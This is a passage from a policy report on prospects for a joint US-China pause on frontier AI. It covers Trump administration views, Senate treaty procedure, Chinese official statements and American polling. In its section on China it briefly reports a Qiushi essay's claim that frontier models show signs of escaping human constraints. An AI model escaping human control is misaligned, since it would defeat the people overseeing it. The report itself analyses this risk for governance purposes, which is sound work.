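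Trump had told the assembled leaders the same day that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he then said he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which uses notes from White House pool reporters, has "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) ("Trump opposed 'globalist regulation' of AI at the APEC summit in China") has "globalist" instead of "robust". If he said "globalist", he was repeating Kratsios's objection to international authorities, which a bilateral deal could avoid. If he said "robust", he was ruling out strict limits of any kind. His remarks in September fit "robust" better.

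The two leaders were due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Sacks against the company leaders

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, made the administration's best arguments against Amodei's September plan. Garekar quotes three. Sacks suspected "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that newer rivals would struggle to meet. He thought a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also doubted the motive was purely altruistic, since a company whose product enabled a devastating cyberattack could be liable for enormous damages. Axios reported in December that he repeated the charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's November plan.

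A company can delay a training run without permission from Washington or Beijing, and the leading American laboratories could together stop for a few months without losing their lead over China. If product liability works as Sacks suggests, it also gives each company a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

Liability, however, gives a company little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost a hundred times what the company is worth, because it cannot pay more than it has. Courts would also be little help after an irreversible loss of control. And if one company stops alone, an American rival may release the same dangerous model a few weeks later. Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). A waiver would let companies slow down together without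 imposing any rules on newcomers, so Sacks could support it without contradicting himself.

Trump's suspicion of the companies conflicts with Sacks's. Trump asked on social media when industry leaders had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks complained that the rules would make the leaders richer. The same rules could hardly do both, since strict limits on frontier training could bankrupt the leaders, while light licensing rules could protect them.

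### Would China's agreement change Trump's mind?

The objections that American officials have raised would need different answers.

| Who | Main objection | Would a verified Chinese halt answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman and Blumenthal, 2023 | Other countries would not stop | Largely, if other developers stopped too |
| Vance, May 2025 | China might not pause | Yes |
| Kratsios, September 2025 | International bodies should not control AI | Only if the treaty gave none of them authority over the United States |
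| Sacks, 2026 | Companies can slow down alone, and rules protect the leaders | No |
| Trump, 2026 | The United States leads, and the danger is not real | No |

Trump's position makes sense if his beliefs are right. In the earlier example, a government that puts its chance of winning, w, at 0.9 should refuse even if its rival is certain to comply, because racing (4w) is then worth 3.6 and mutual restraint only 3. The American advantage in chips makes a figure that high plausible, even though the lead is only a few months. An official who believed this and expected the winner to control the technology would expect to lose a great deal by stopping.

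The calculation changes if the winner may be unable to control what it has built. If this has probability u and an outcome worth 0, racing is worth 4w(1 − u), which at w = 0.9 falls below 3 once u passes one sixth. Trump rejects the possibility outright, which sets u at zero. He therefore disagrees with the campaigners mainly about the danger, and proof that AI can escape control would do more to change his mind than China signing a treaty. The threshold would be lower than one sixth if losing control were worse than losing the race, as most of the campaigners believe.

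If both governments agree that the United States has a chance w of winning the race, and one of them must win, China's chance is 1 − w. The United States will accept equal restraint only if w is below three quarters, and China only if w is above one quarter. If the United States refuses while it is far ahead and waits for its lead to shrink, China may move ahead and refuse for the same reason. The time to bargain is while the race is fairly close, or while the leader still has something to trade. Rhodium Group's projections suggest that strict chip controls could give less of an advantage in 2030 than in 2027, which favors bargaining sooner.

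A deal could also preserve the American lead. If both countries froze all frontier training, the United States would stay ahead for as long as the freeze lasted, and Trump could call that winning. But the freeze would leave China in the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. Negotiators would have to find terms that Trump, but not Xi, saw as preserving the American lead.

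Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration is almost alone in insisting that AI must accelerate without governments setting ground rules. That is a fair description of its position on rules, and even Xi has said that AI must stay under human control. But the White House is less isolated in opposing a halt to AI, since Hsiao reports that European governments also said after Amodei's essay that a halt was not an option.

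### Bills and hearings in Congress

Congress has held many hearings on AI but has passed no comprehensive law. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed licensing powerful models and creating an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two months later the same subcommittee heard from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell both favoured international cooperation on AI safety. Members have since introduced bills that address parts of the subject.

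| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, 2023 | Senator Markey, Representatives Lieu, Beyer and Buck | Forbid spending on nuclear launches that AI decides | Not passed, but the defence law of December 2024 made human control of such decisions official policy |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Require developers to put advanced models through federal testing | Not passed |
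| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, 2026 | Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez | Halt new AI data centres until Congress has passed safeguards | Not passed |

The data centre bill makes the end of its halt conditional on American law, and no part of the bill depends on China's actions. No known bill would start American limits once China had accepted equal ones, as in the certification law described earlier. Neither chamber is known to have passed a resolution calling for an international limit on frontier AI.

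In September 2026 congressional leaders agreed that something should be done but had no firm plans, according to Garekar. Proposals included a ban on superintelligence and measures on biological and nuclear risks from AI. When Johnson called for action, the House minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, criticised Republican leaders for letting members go home for the last part of the month.

### What Senate consent would require

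A president who wanted a treaty would negotiate it, sign it and send it to the Senate. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee would hold hearings and could vote to send the full Senate a resolution consenting to ratification. Two thirds of the senators present must approve the resolution, which means 67 if all 100 attend, so 34 can block it. If the Senate consents, the president decides whether to ratify the treaty. Unlike a bill, a pending treaty does not lapse when a new Congress begins, but the committee's chair can leave it without a hearing for years.

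The Senate has given arms control treaties the required two-thirds majority when both parties saw a benefit. It approved the INF treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010. It rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and many opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests. That doubt would be stronger for hidden AI training runs.

Senators can also attach conditions to their consent, and in 1997 they twice considered making American membership depend on a rival. In one case, that July, they voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement limiting rich countries' emissions unless it also limited those of developing countries, including China. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate.

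Three months before the climate vote, senators had considered a similar condition on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A draft of the consent resolution barred the president from ratifying until China, Iran, North Korea and several other states had done so. Supporters objected that this would let those governments decide whether the United States could join, and the Senate removed the condition before approving the treaty by 74 to 26. The United States and China deposited their ratifications on the same day, 25 April 1997. North Korea has not joined, so the condition would still be keeping the United States out.

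An AI treaty would probably need a condition like this to get 67 Senate votes, and the 1997 debate suggests how to write it. The resolution of ratification could bar the president from depositing the US ratification until China was ready to deposit its own, and name no other country. The condition would work even if the treaty's entry-into-force clause were poorly drafted.

A president could try to avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties with an agreement that a simple majority of each chamber approves. Congress approved the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles this way in 1972. American law forbids the government to limit the armed forces or their weapons "in a militarily significant manner" without either a treaty or legislation, so a deal that covered military AI would need more than the president's signature. Limits on private companies would probably need a statute even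 if the agreement were a treaty. Congress did not pass the law applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to American industry until October 1998, 18 months after ratification. During a similar delay, American companies could keep training AI models even though the United States was already obliged to stop them.

### After the midterms

Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January. AI had become a campaign issue, mostly because of data centres, electricity bills and jobs. ABC News reported in September that former President Barack Obama had urged Democrats to run on a plan for AI safety.

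A Democratic majority can hold hearings, demand documents about the talks with China and attach reporting requirements to the defence budget. It could also pass a law funding research on verification, which would make a later treaty easier, but overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. It cannot make the president negotiate a treaty or submit one to the Senate. Even with 52 Senate seats, Democrats would need 15 Republican votes to approve a treaty.

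Those votes could be won. Hawley, a Republican, wants mandatory testing, and in July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states. But Republican senators would be far more likely to support a treaty that Trump had negotiated than one he opposed, and his term runs until January 2029.

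## How the Chinese government has responded

Chinese officials warn about losing control of AI more readily than the Trump administration does, and they often call for international rules. As far as the public record shows, none has accepted or rejected a pause that would also bind the United States.

### What Beijing has proposed since 2023

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for AI to remain under human control, for risk-based testing, and for discussions at the UN about an international body to govern AI. It also states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a phrase that in practice refers to American chip controls.

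In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters there. Under the plan, countries would share information about AI threats, work towards common safety tests and build data centres faster. An organisation with those aims would resemble a development agency more than it would the inspectorates in MIRI's drafts.

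China's domestic law also leaves companies free to train models of any size for their own use. Since August 2023, companies have had to follow special rules when they offer generative AI to the public, and many must pass a security assessment first. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

### The pact that nobody signed in Beijing

Official Chinese accounts of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 do not mention an AI safety pact, although some online reports claim that the United States and China signed one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), which summarizes the leaders' talks on 14 May, lists trade, health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement as areas for cooperation and leaves out AI. The ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and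 Common Understandings* (2026), in which Wang discussed the results at length the next day, does not mention AI either.

In response to a reporter's question four days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the Chinese and U.S. leaders had discussed AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

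The claim may come from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. A protocol can be a treaty, as in Kyoto, or just a procedure. According to a report carried by SpaceWar, Bessent also told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", which suggests that they had not yet agreed on anything to sign.

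The talks began in September, during a round of trade negotiations in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Both men also negotiate tariffs, so it will be hard to follow MacCarthy and Schonander's recommendation to keep AI safety separate from trade. But if China ever wants chips in return for a limit on training, the officials needed to negotiate that exchange are already meeting.

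Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the results. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, Bessent said in mid-November that the channel for AI incidents promised during the visit was still being set up.

### From "fear-mongering" to human survival

Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown and for measures to hold China back, and Beijing's first response was hostile. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents the ministry's remarks as a reply to the proposed measures against China.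 Guo did not say whether China would slow down if American companies did.

Official language about the danger itself became stronger in November, when Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The 2023 initiative contains almost the same phrase, but this time Xi raised it with an American president.

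That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi essays indicate what Party members may safely say, and sometimes where policy is heading, but they don't commit the government to anything.

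### Asked directly about a pause

On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. The reporter cited Amodei's condition in full, according to the Chinese version published by the business news outlet Yicai.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered, "We noted relevant remarks." She said that governments should calibrate their regulation of AI and promptly strengthen safeguards against losing control of it. She added that China supported cooperation on AI safety at the UN and a global framework built on "broad-based consensus". In the transcript, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026* (2026), she says nothing about pausing, slowing down or verification.

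Little can be concluded from Mao's answer, since she was responding to the head of a company. No American government has offered China a joint limit, and Trump has ruled out slowing AI development, so Beijing loses nothing by answering evasively. If Mao had said yes, other governments would have asked when American inspectors could visit Chinese data centres. If she had said no, Amodei and others could have blamed China for the lack of a pause.

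#### Consensus and a limit on training

A government can support a global framework for years without stopping any training runs. To accept a limit, China would have to agree to a numerical cap, a starting date and a way for others to check its compliance.

A strict limit is less likely if nearly 200 governments must broadly agree on it, because those that want their own AI industries can weaken or delay it. The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution by consensus in July 2024, but it was about helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which few governments would oppose. A better reason for China to prefer the UN may be to keep the United States and its allies from writing the rules by themselves. China has still been willing to deal with Washington alone, on nuclear weapons in 2024 and on the incident channel in 2026, so its preference for the UN need not rule out a bilateral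 treaty.

Mao's answer to another question that day shows how China can support a goal without accepting the limit. Asked about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, she said that China had advocated a complete ban on nuclear weapons since the day it acquired them, and that its position matched the treaty's ultimate goal. But China has not joined the treaty. Mao said that disarmament should proceed step by step, with "undiminished security for all", and China has long held that the United States and Russia, which have far more warheads, must cut theirs first. If China applied the same principle to AI, it might ask American companies to stop before Chinese ones, which is the opposite of the order Amodei wants, or to accept a lower limit.

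### Evidence that China would join a fair deal

In the earlier example, China should want an equal halt more than the United States does. If it thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 4 × 0.3, or 1.2, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. A halt would also let it stop paying for a race it expects to lose. This assumes that Chinese leaders believe there is a race to superintelligence, which they have never said publicly.

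Chinese commentators have been fairly encouraging about talks. In June 2026 the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). After the Beijing summit, scholars at Fudan University (2026) wrote that long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". The optimism can be strained, as in the response to a foreign ministry statement before the summit. The ministry said only that it had no specific information to release about an AI dialogue, and a related analysis from Fudan University described this as a sign that AI was a key item for the diplomats.

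A few eminent Chinese scientists support a ban on developing superintelligence, which goes much further than talks. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that the technology can be built safely. Their signatures show that a prominent person in China can publicly support a ban, but neither speaks for the government.

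China's record on nuclear treaties is better evidence, because China gave something up by joining them. It denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for years, then joined in 1992 on the original terms. In 1996 it signed the nuclear test ban the day it opened for signature. China had conducted 45 tests by then and the United States more than 1,000, so China accepted a limit that left its rival with far more test data. But China had carried out two of its tests that summer, while negotiators were finishing the text, and announced a moratorium only after the second. An AI treaty that exempted existing models would give China the same reason to complete its largest training runs first.

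### Talks as a way to catch up

Many Americans suspect that China would use negotiations to gain time and chips. Chinese officials give some grounds for this suspicion by nearly always mentioning AI development together with governance. In September, for example, the government described dialogue with Washington as a pathway for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). An official who sees dialogue that way probably expects it to bring China more technology, or at least fewer restrictions.

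How much China could gain by stalling depends on what the United States does during the talks. If American companies slowed to half speed as a gesture of goodwill and Chinese companies didn't slow at all, a six-month lead would be gone in a year. Under a treaty that takes effect only when China joins, American companies would not have to slow down until then, so stalling would gain China nothing unless Washington relaxed its chip controls to keep the talks going. The suspicion that China would stall is therefore a stronger argument against pausing first, as Lifland proposes, than against a conditional treaty.

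So far the talks have brought China little relief on chips. Nvidia's chief executive travelled with Trump to Beijing in May, but neither government announced anything about the company's advanced chips. The disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved when Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The new American rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, the day of that meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

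The controls do not appear to have made Beijing refuse to talk. Xi asked for coordination on AI safety on the day the rule took effect. Mao's answer in December referred only to the UN and other multilateral platforms. This could mean Beijing had lost interest in a bilateral deal, but she may have been repeating the ministry's usual line. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether the controls make it more willing to accept a limit, because it is falling behind, or less willing, because it sees any limit as another form of containment.

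### Enforcement inside China

Even if Beijing signed in good faith, its political system might make the limits hard to enforce. *A Narrow Path*, the plan for a 20-year halt, relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can shut down a training run or revoke a company's licence. Critics object that China has no such regulators, because the Communist Party has authority over every regulator in the country. Officials could pressure a regulator to overlook a favoured company's training run.

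China can nevertheless stop a company quickly when its leaders want to. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing was expected to raise at least $34 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision personally. The Party also has committees inside many technology companies, which could help enforce a limit if the leadership wanted one, or help conceal a violation it had ordered.

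Local governments are a separate problem for enforcement because they compete for investment and have often protected polluting factories from national rules. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air quality monitors to improve the readings. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams into the provinces. A local government that depended on an AI company for jobs and prestige would have similar reasons to hide a data centre.

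Mainland China has 31 provincial governments. If each independently had a 3 per cent chance of hiding a forbidden cluster in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.97³¹, or about 61 per cent. The United States could then find a real violation even if Chinese leaders were honest, and would struggle to tell it apart from a secret national project. A treaty could give Beijing a short deadline to shut down the cluster and let inspectors in before American companies were free to resume.

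International inspectors would also make the independence of Chinese regulators less important. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the coalition's own technical body would approve and monitor declared training runs in China, regardless of what Chinese regulators thought of them. China's nuclear agencies answer to the government, but the country already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to some of its civilian nuclear plants. However, China chooses which plants the agency may inspect and excludes its military sites. For an AI treaty, secret government data centres would be the most important places to inspect.

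## What the public says about pausing alone or together

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but pollsters have rarely asked whether they would still want that if China did not slow down too. No known survey compares support for an American pause with support for the same pause shared with China. The best evidence would come from a survey experiment that described one version to a random half of respondents and the other version to the rest. A poll that asked everyone about both would be nearly as useful. Comparing separate polls gives much weaker evidence, because they also differ in wording, date and sample.

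### The nearest experiments

In 2018 the research group GovAI showed Americans randomly chosen messages about an AI arms race. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the messages had little effect on people's views, except that those who read about the dangers of a race became less keen on investing more in military AI. The experiment did not test support for a pause.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of hypothetical rules for AI at work, in policing and in war. The rules varied randomly in whether they favoured safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or companies, and were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule that favoured safety than one that favoured innovation, but only about three points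 more likely to choose an international rule than a national one. If each person judged one pair in each of the three areas, the margin of error on that three-point difference is a little under one point, before allowing for sample weighting.

Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. With 2,012 Americans, the margin of error is about two points, so the experiment could have missed a small American preference but probably not a large one. Respondents were not told whether China would follow the international rules.

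Another experiment randomly set the number of countries taking part in a hypothetical AI agreement at 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195. Voters' strongest preference was for broad participation. This is mildly encouraging for a shared pause, although an agreement could have 160 members and still leave out China.

America's New Majority Project, a polling group linked to the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, asked Americans whether they preferred policies that let the country develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for such policies rose by 14 points, to 33 per cent. The poll had no control group, and some people may have changed their answer because they guessed what the pollster was testing. Even so, two thirds did not choose the fastest development.

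### Wanting both safety and the lead

A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly. In the same survey, 79 per cent wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent held both views (80 + 79 − 100). Someone who holds both might support a pause only if China joined it, or might think the American lead is long enough to allow for some rules. Gallup's questions don't distinguish between these positions.

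The think tank RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans in March and April 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher (RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Yet when the same people were asked whom they would trust most to run advanced AI, multinational and public-private partnerships were more popular than the American government or private firms (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The most common single answer, though, was "none of the above".

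Sargent and colleagues also tested whether fear of China changed these answers. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership raised the odds of choosing the American government over "none of the above" by about 14 per cent, but had no significant effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Worry about China therefore doesn't seem to turn people against sharing control, but the question did not name any members, so many may have pictured a partnership with allies.

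Americans may care more about human control of AI than about competing with other countries. In the poll behind AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In a June survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 43 per cent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Respondents rated these aims without having to choose between them.

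Pew also found that more Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is. Among men, 31 per cent named China and 18 per cent the United States. Among women, the figures were 41 and 7 per cent. Most measurements put American companies several months ahead. A voter who thinks China is ahead may see a joint freeze as accepting second place, so a president could not easily persuade such voters that a freeze would preserve an American lead.

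### When voters have to choose

Several pollsters have made people choose between caution and competition. None of them offered a pause that China would share.

| Poll of Americans | Cautious option | Competitive option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, reported by Time | Use the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
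| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the country might lose its lead | Keep the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slow down and perhaps fall behind | Do not accept that risk | Split |
| Public First | Responsible development, even if countries like China take the lead | Stay at the technological frontier | 35% to 43% |

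The largest majority for caution comes from the Fox News poll of registered voters, described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). The wording of the cautious option did not include the risk that China might get ahead, so people could choose it and assume that the United States would stay in front. Public First included that risk in its question, and the frontier option won narrowly.

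Wording does not explain everything, because Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a majority for caution on a question that mentioned falling behind China. "Stricter rules" may sound like less of a sacrifice than letting China lead. Politico's question comes closest to describing a country slowing down alone. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of those polled saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

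The cautious option in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll is the only one that would restrain every country. The United States would use its advantage to impose restrictions on others, rather than negotiate a treaty with them. The institute campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI.

### "Pause", "slow down" and "ban"

When a pollster asks about a pause without mentioning other countries, respondents have to guess what those countries would do. In an invented example, 25 per cent of voters would back a pause whatever China did, 40 per cent would back one only if China paused too, and 35 per cent would oppose a pause either way. A question that mentioned only "a pause" could then get anything from 25 to 65 per cent support, depending on what the 40 per cent assumed about China. A poll can therefore show high support for slowing down even when very few people support slowing down alone.

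Support also varies with other details of the wording. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked about the six-month pause proposed in that year's open letter, and 69.1 per cent supported it, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). The polling company YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent support with other versions of the question. Rethink Priorities, another research group, found 51 per cent support when its question said that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter, according to Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*.

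Newer polls cover longer and stricter measures. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, asked about open-ended pauses. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared a temporary ban with two alternatives. In September, the progressive firm Data for Progress asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, as reported by Common Dreams, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered respondents four speeds of AI development.

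| Poll of Americans | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulation is stronger | 67% for, 16% against |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Pause immediately until safety is proven | Just under two thirds for |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or have no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
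| The same poll | 1,007 likely voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI until there are rules, and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | American adults | Choose one of four speeds | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

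Support for the AI Policy Institute's ban fell by 42 points when voters could choose mandatory standards instead, ten times the poll's 4.2-point margin of error. Many people who say yes to a pause may therefore just want the government to do something about AI. The Quinnipiac result fits this, since far fewer people chose to stop than supported a pause in the yes-or-no questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

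Polls not run by campaign groups also find that most people want a slower pace. AP-NORC, which has no stake in a pause, found that 64 per cent think AI is developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right pace and 8 per cent too slowly. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists a March Ipsos poll in which 66 per cent said development needed to slow down. Opinion may have changed less since 2023 than it seems. Only 48.9 per cent of the Sentience Institute's 2023 sample said "too fast", but 18.6 per cent weren't sure. Among those who gave a view, 60 per cent said "too fast".

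These polls also provide little evidence of what Americans would give up for a pause. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent support for making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI. No known poll has asked Americans whether they would support a pause after telling them that it might reduce economic growth, delay new medicines or lower the value of the stocks in their pension funds.

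#### Would people trust an agreement?

America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. Someone who is sure that China would cheat would expect a joint pause to leave the United States pausing alone. Inspections might reassure some of these people, but no known poll has measured support for a joint pause both with and without them.

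In a survey, CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, showed Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning weapons that choose and kill targets without human control. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that the United States could give its enemies the upper hand by restraining itself and its allies. Afterwards, 74 per cent still wanted the United States to work for a treaty with an international agency to enforce it. Support for an enforced ban can evidently remain high after people hear the argument about rivals, at least when the ban covers such weapons. Support for a pause on frontier AI might be lower, because people already use and benefit from the technology.

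### The 2025 statement against superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 would lift its ban only once there was strong public support and scientific agreement on safety. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama, which is good evidence that people with opposing politics can support a ban. The list is poor evidence of how many people support one, because the signers chose to sign, and 100,000 people would be fewer than one in a thousand American adults even if all of them were American adults.

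The statement has no condition about rivals, so a signatory might want the United States to stop at once or only when everyone else does. The major AI labs declined to sign. *Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears* raises the question of what would happen if some countries did not follow the rules.

In a survey by Bryson Gillette, 64 per cent of American adults said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once people had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. This includes 30 per cent who said never. But 59 per cent called competing with other countries a good reason to develop it, so at least 23 per cent must have given both answers.

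### Party differences grow when rivals come in

Democrats and Republicans mostly agree that AI should be under control. They disagree more about foreign countries.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control (AI Policy Institute) | 84% | 83% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 88% | 79% |
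| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Data for Progress) | 72% | 63% |
| Coordinate with allies on standards (AI Policy Institute) | 55% | 49% |
| Restrict AI exports to adversaries (AI Policy Institute) | 61% | 72% |
| Do not trust China's Communist Party to keep an AI agreement (America's New Majority Project) | 66% | 82% |

A Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters in May 2026 asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. Voters split 51 to 49, within the three-point margin of error, with the two parties on opposite sides. Politico also found that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize the lead over China. A Republican president would therefore meet more resistance from these voters to the word "treaty" than to the word "safety". Inspections and the right to resume AI development if China cheated would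 probably matter most to them.

The Sanders and Casar bill would pause American development without waiting for China. It would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Common Dreams reports that Data for Progress asked about the pause and the ban. The 63 per cent support among Republicans is therefore the best sign in these polls that a national pause could appeal to them, but it doesn't show that they considered what China would do.

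### China, Britain and the European Union

There is little evidence from China. The Jamestown Foundation's survey of students at elite Chinese universities found less desire for a pause than the American polls of 2023. Such students may one day hold power, but they don't represent the Chinese public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, but their preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. They may favour national rules because they trust their own government or expect foreigners to write the international ones. Some may have given the answer that seemed safest.

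In Britain, a YouGov poll found that 74 per cent wanted the government to prevent the rapid creation of superhuman AI, and over 60 per cent supported a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, according to *Polls and surveys*, a list by the campaign group PauseAI. The apparently lower support for the treaty doesn't mean that Britons would rather act alone, because a ban is also a stronger measure than preventing rapid development.

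Germany is the only EU member in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, and Germans preferred both safety and international rules. There is no known EU-wide poll on pausing AI alone or together with other countries.

### Do voters care enough?

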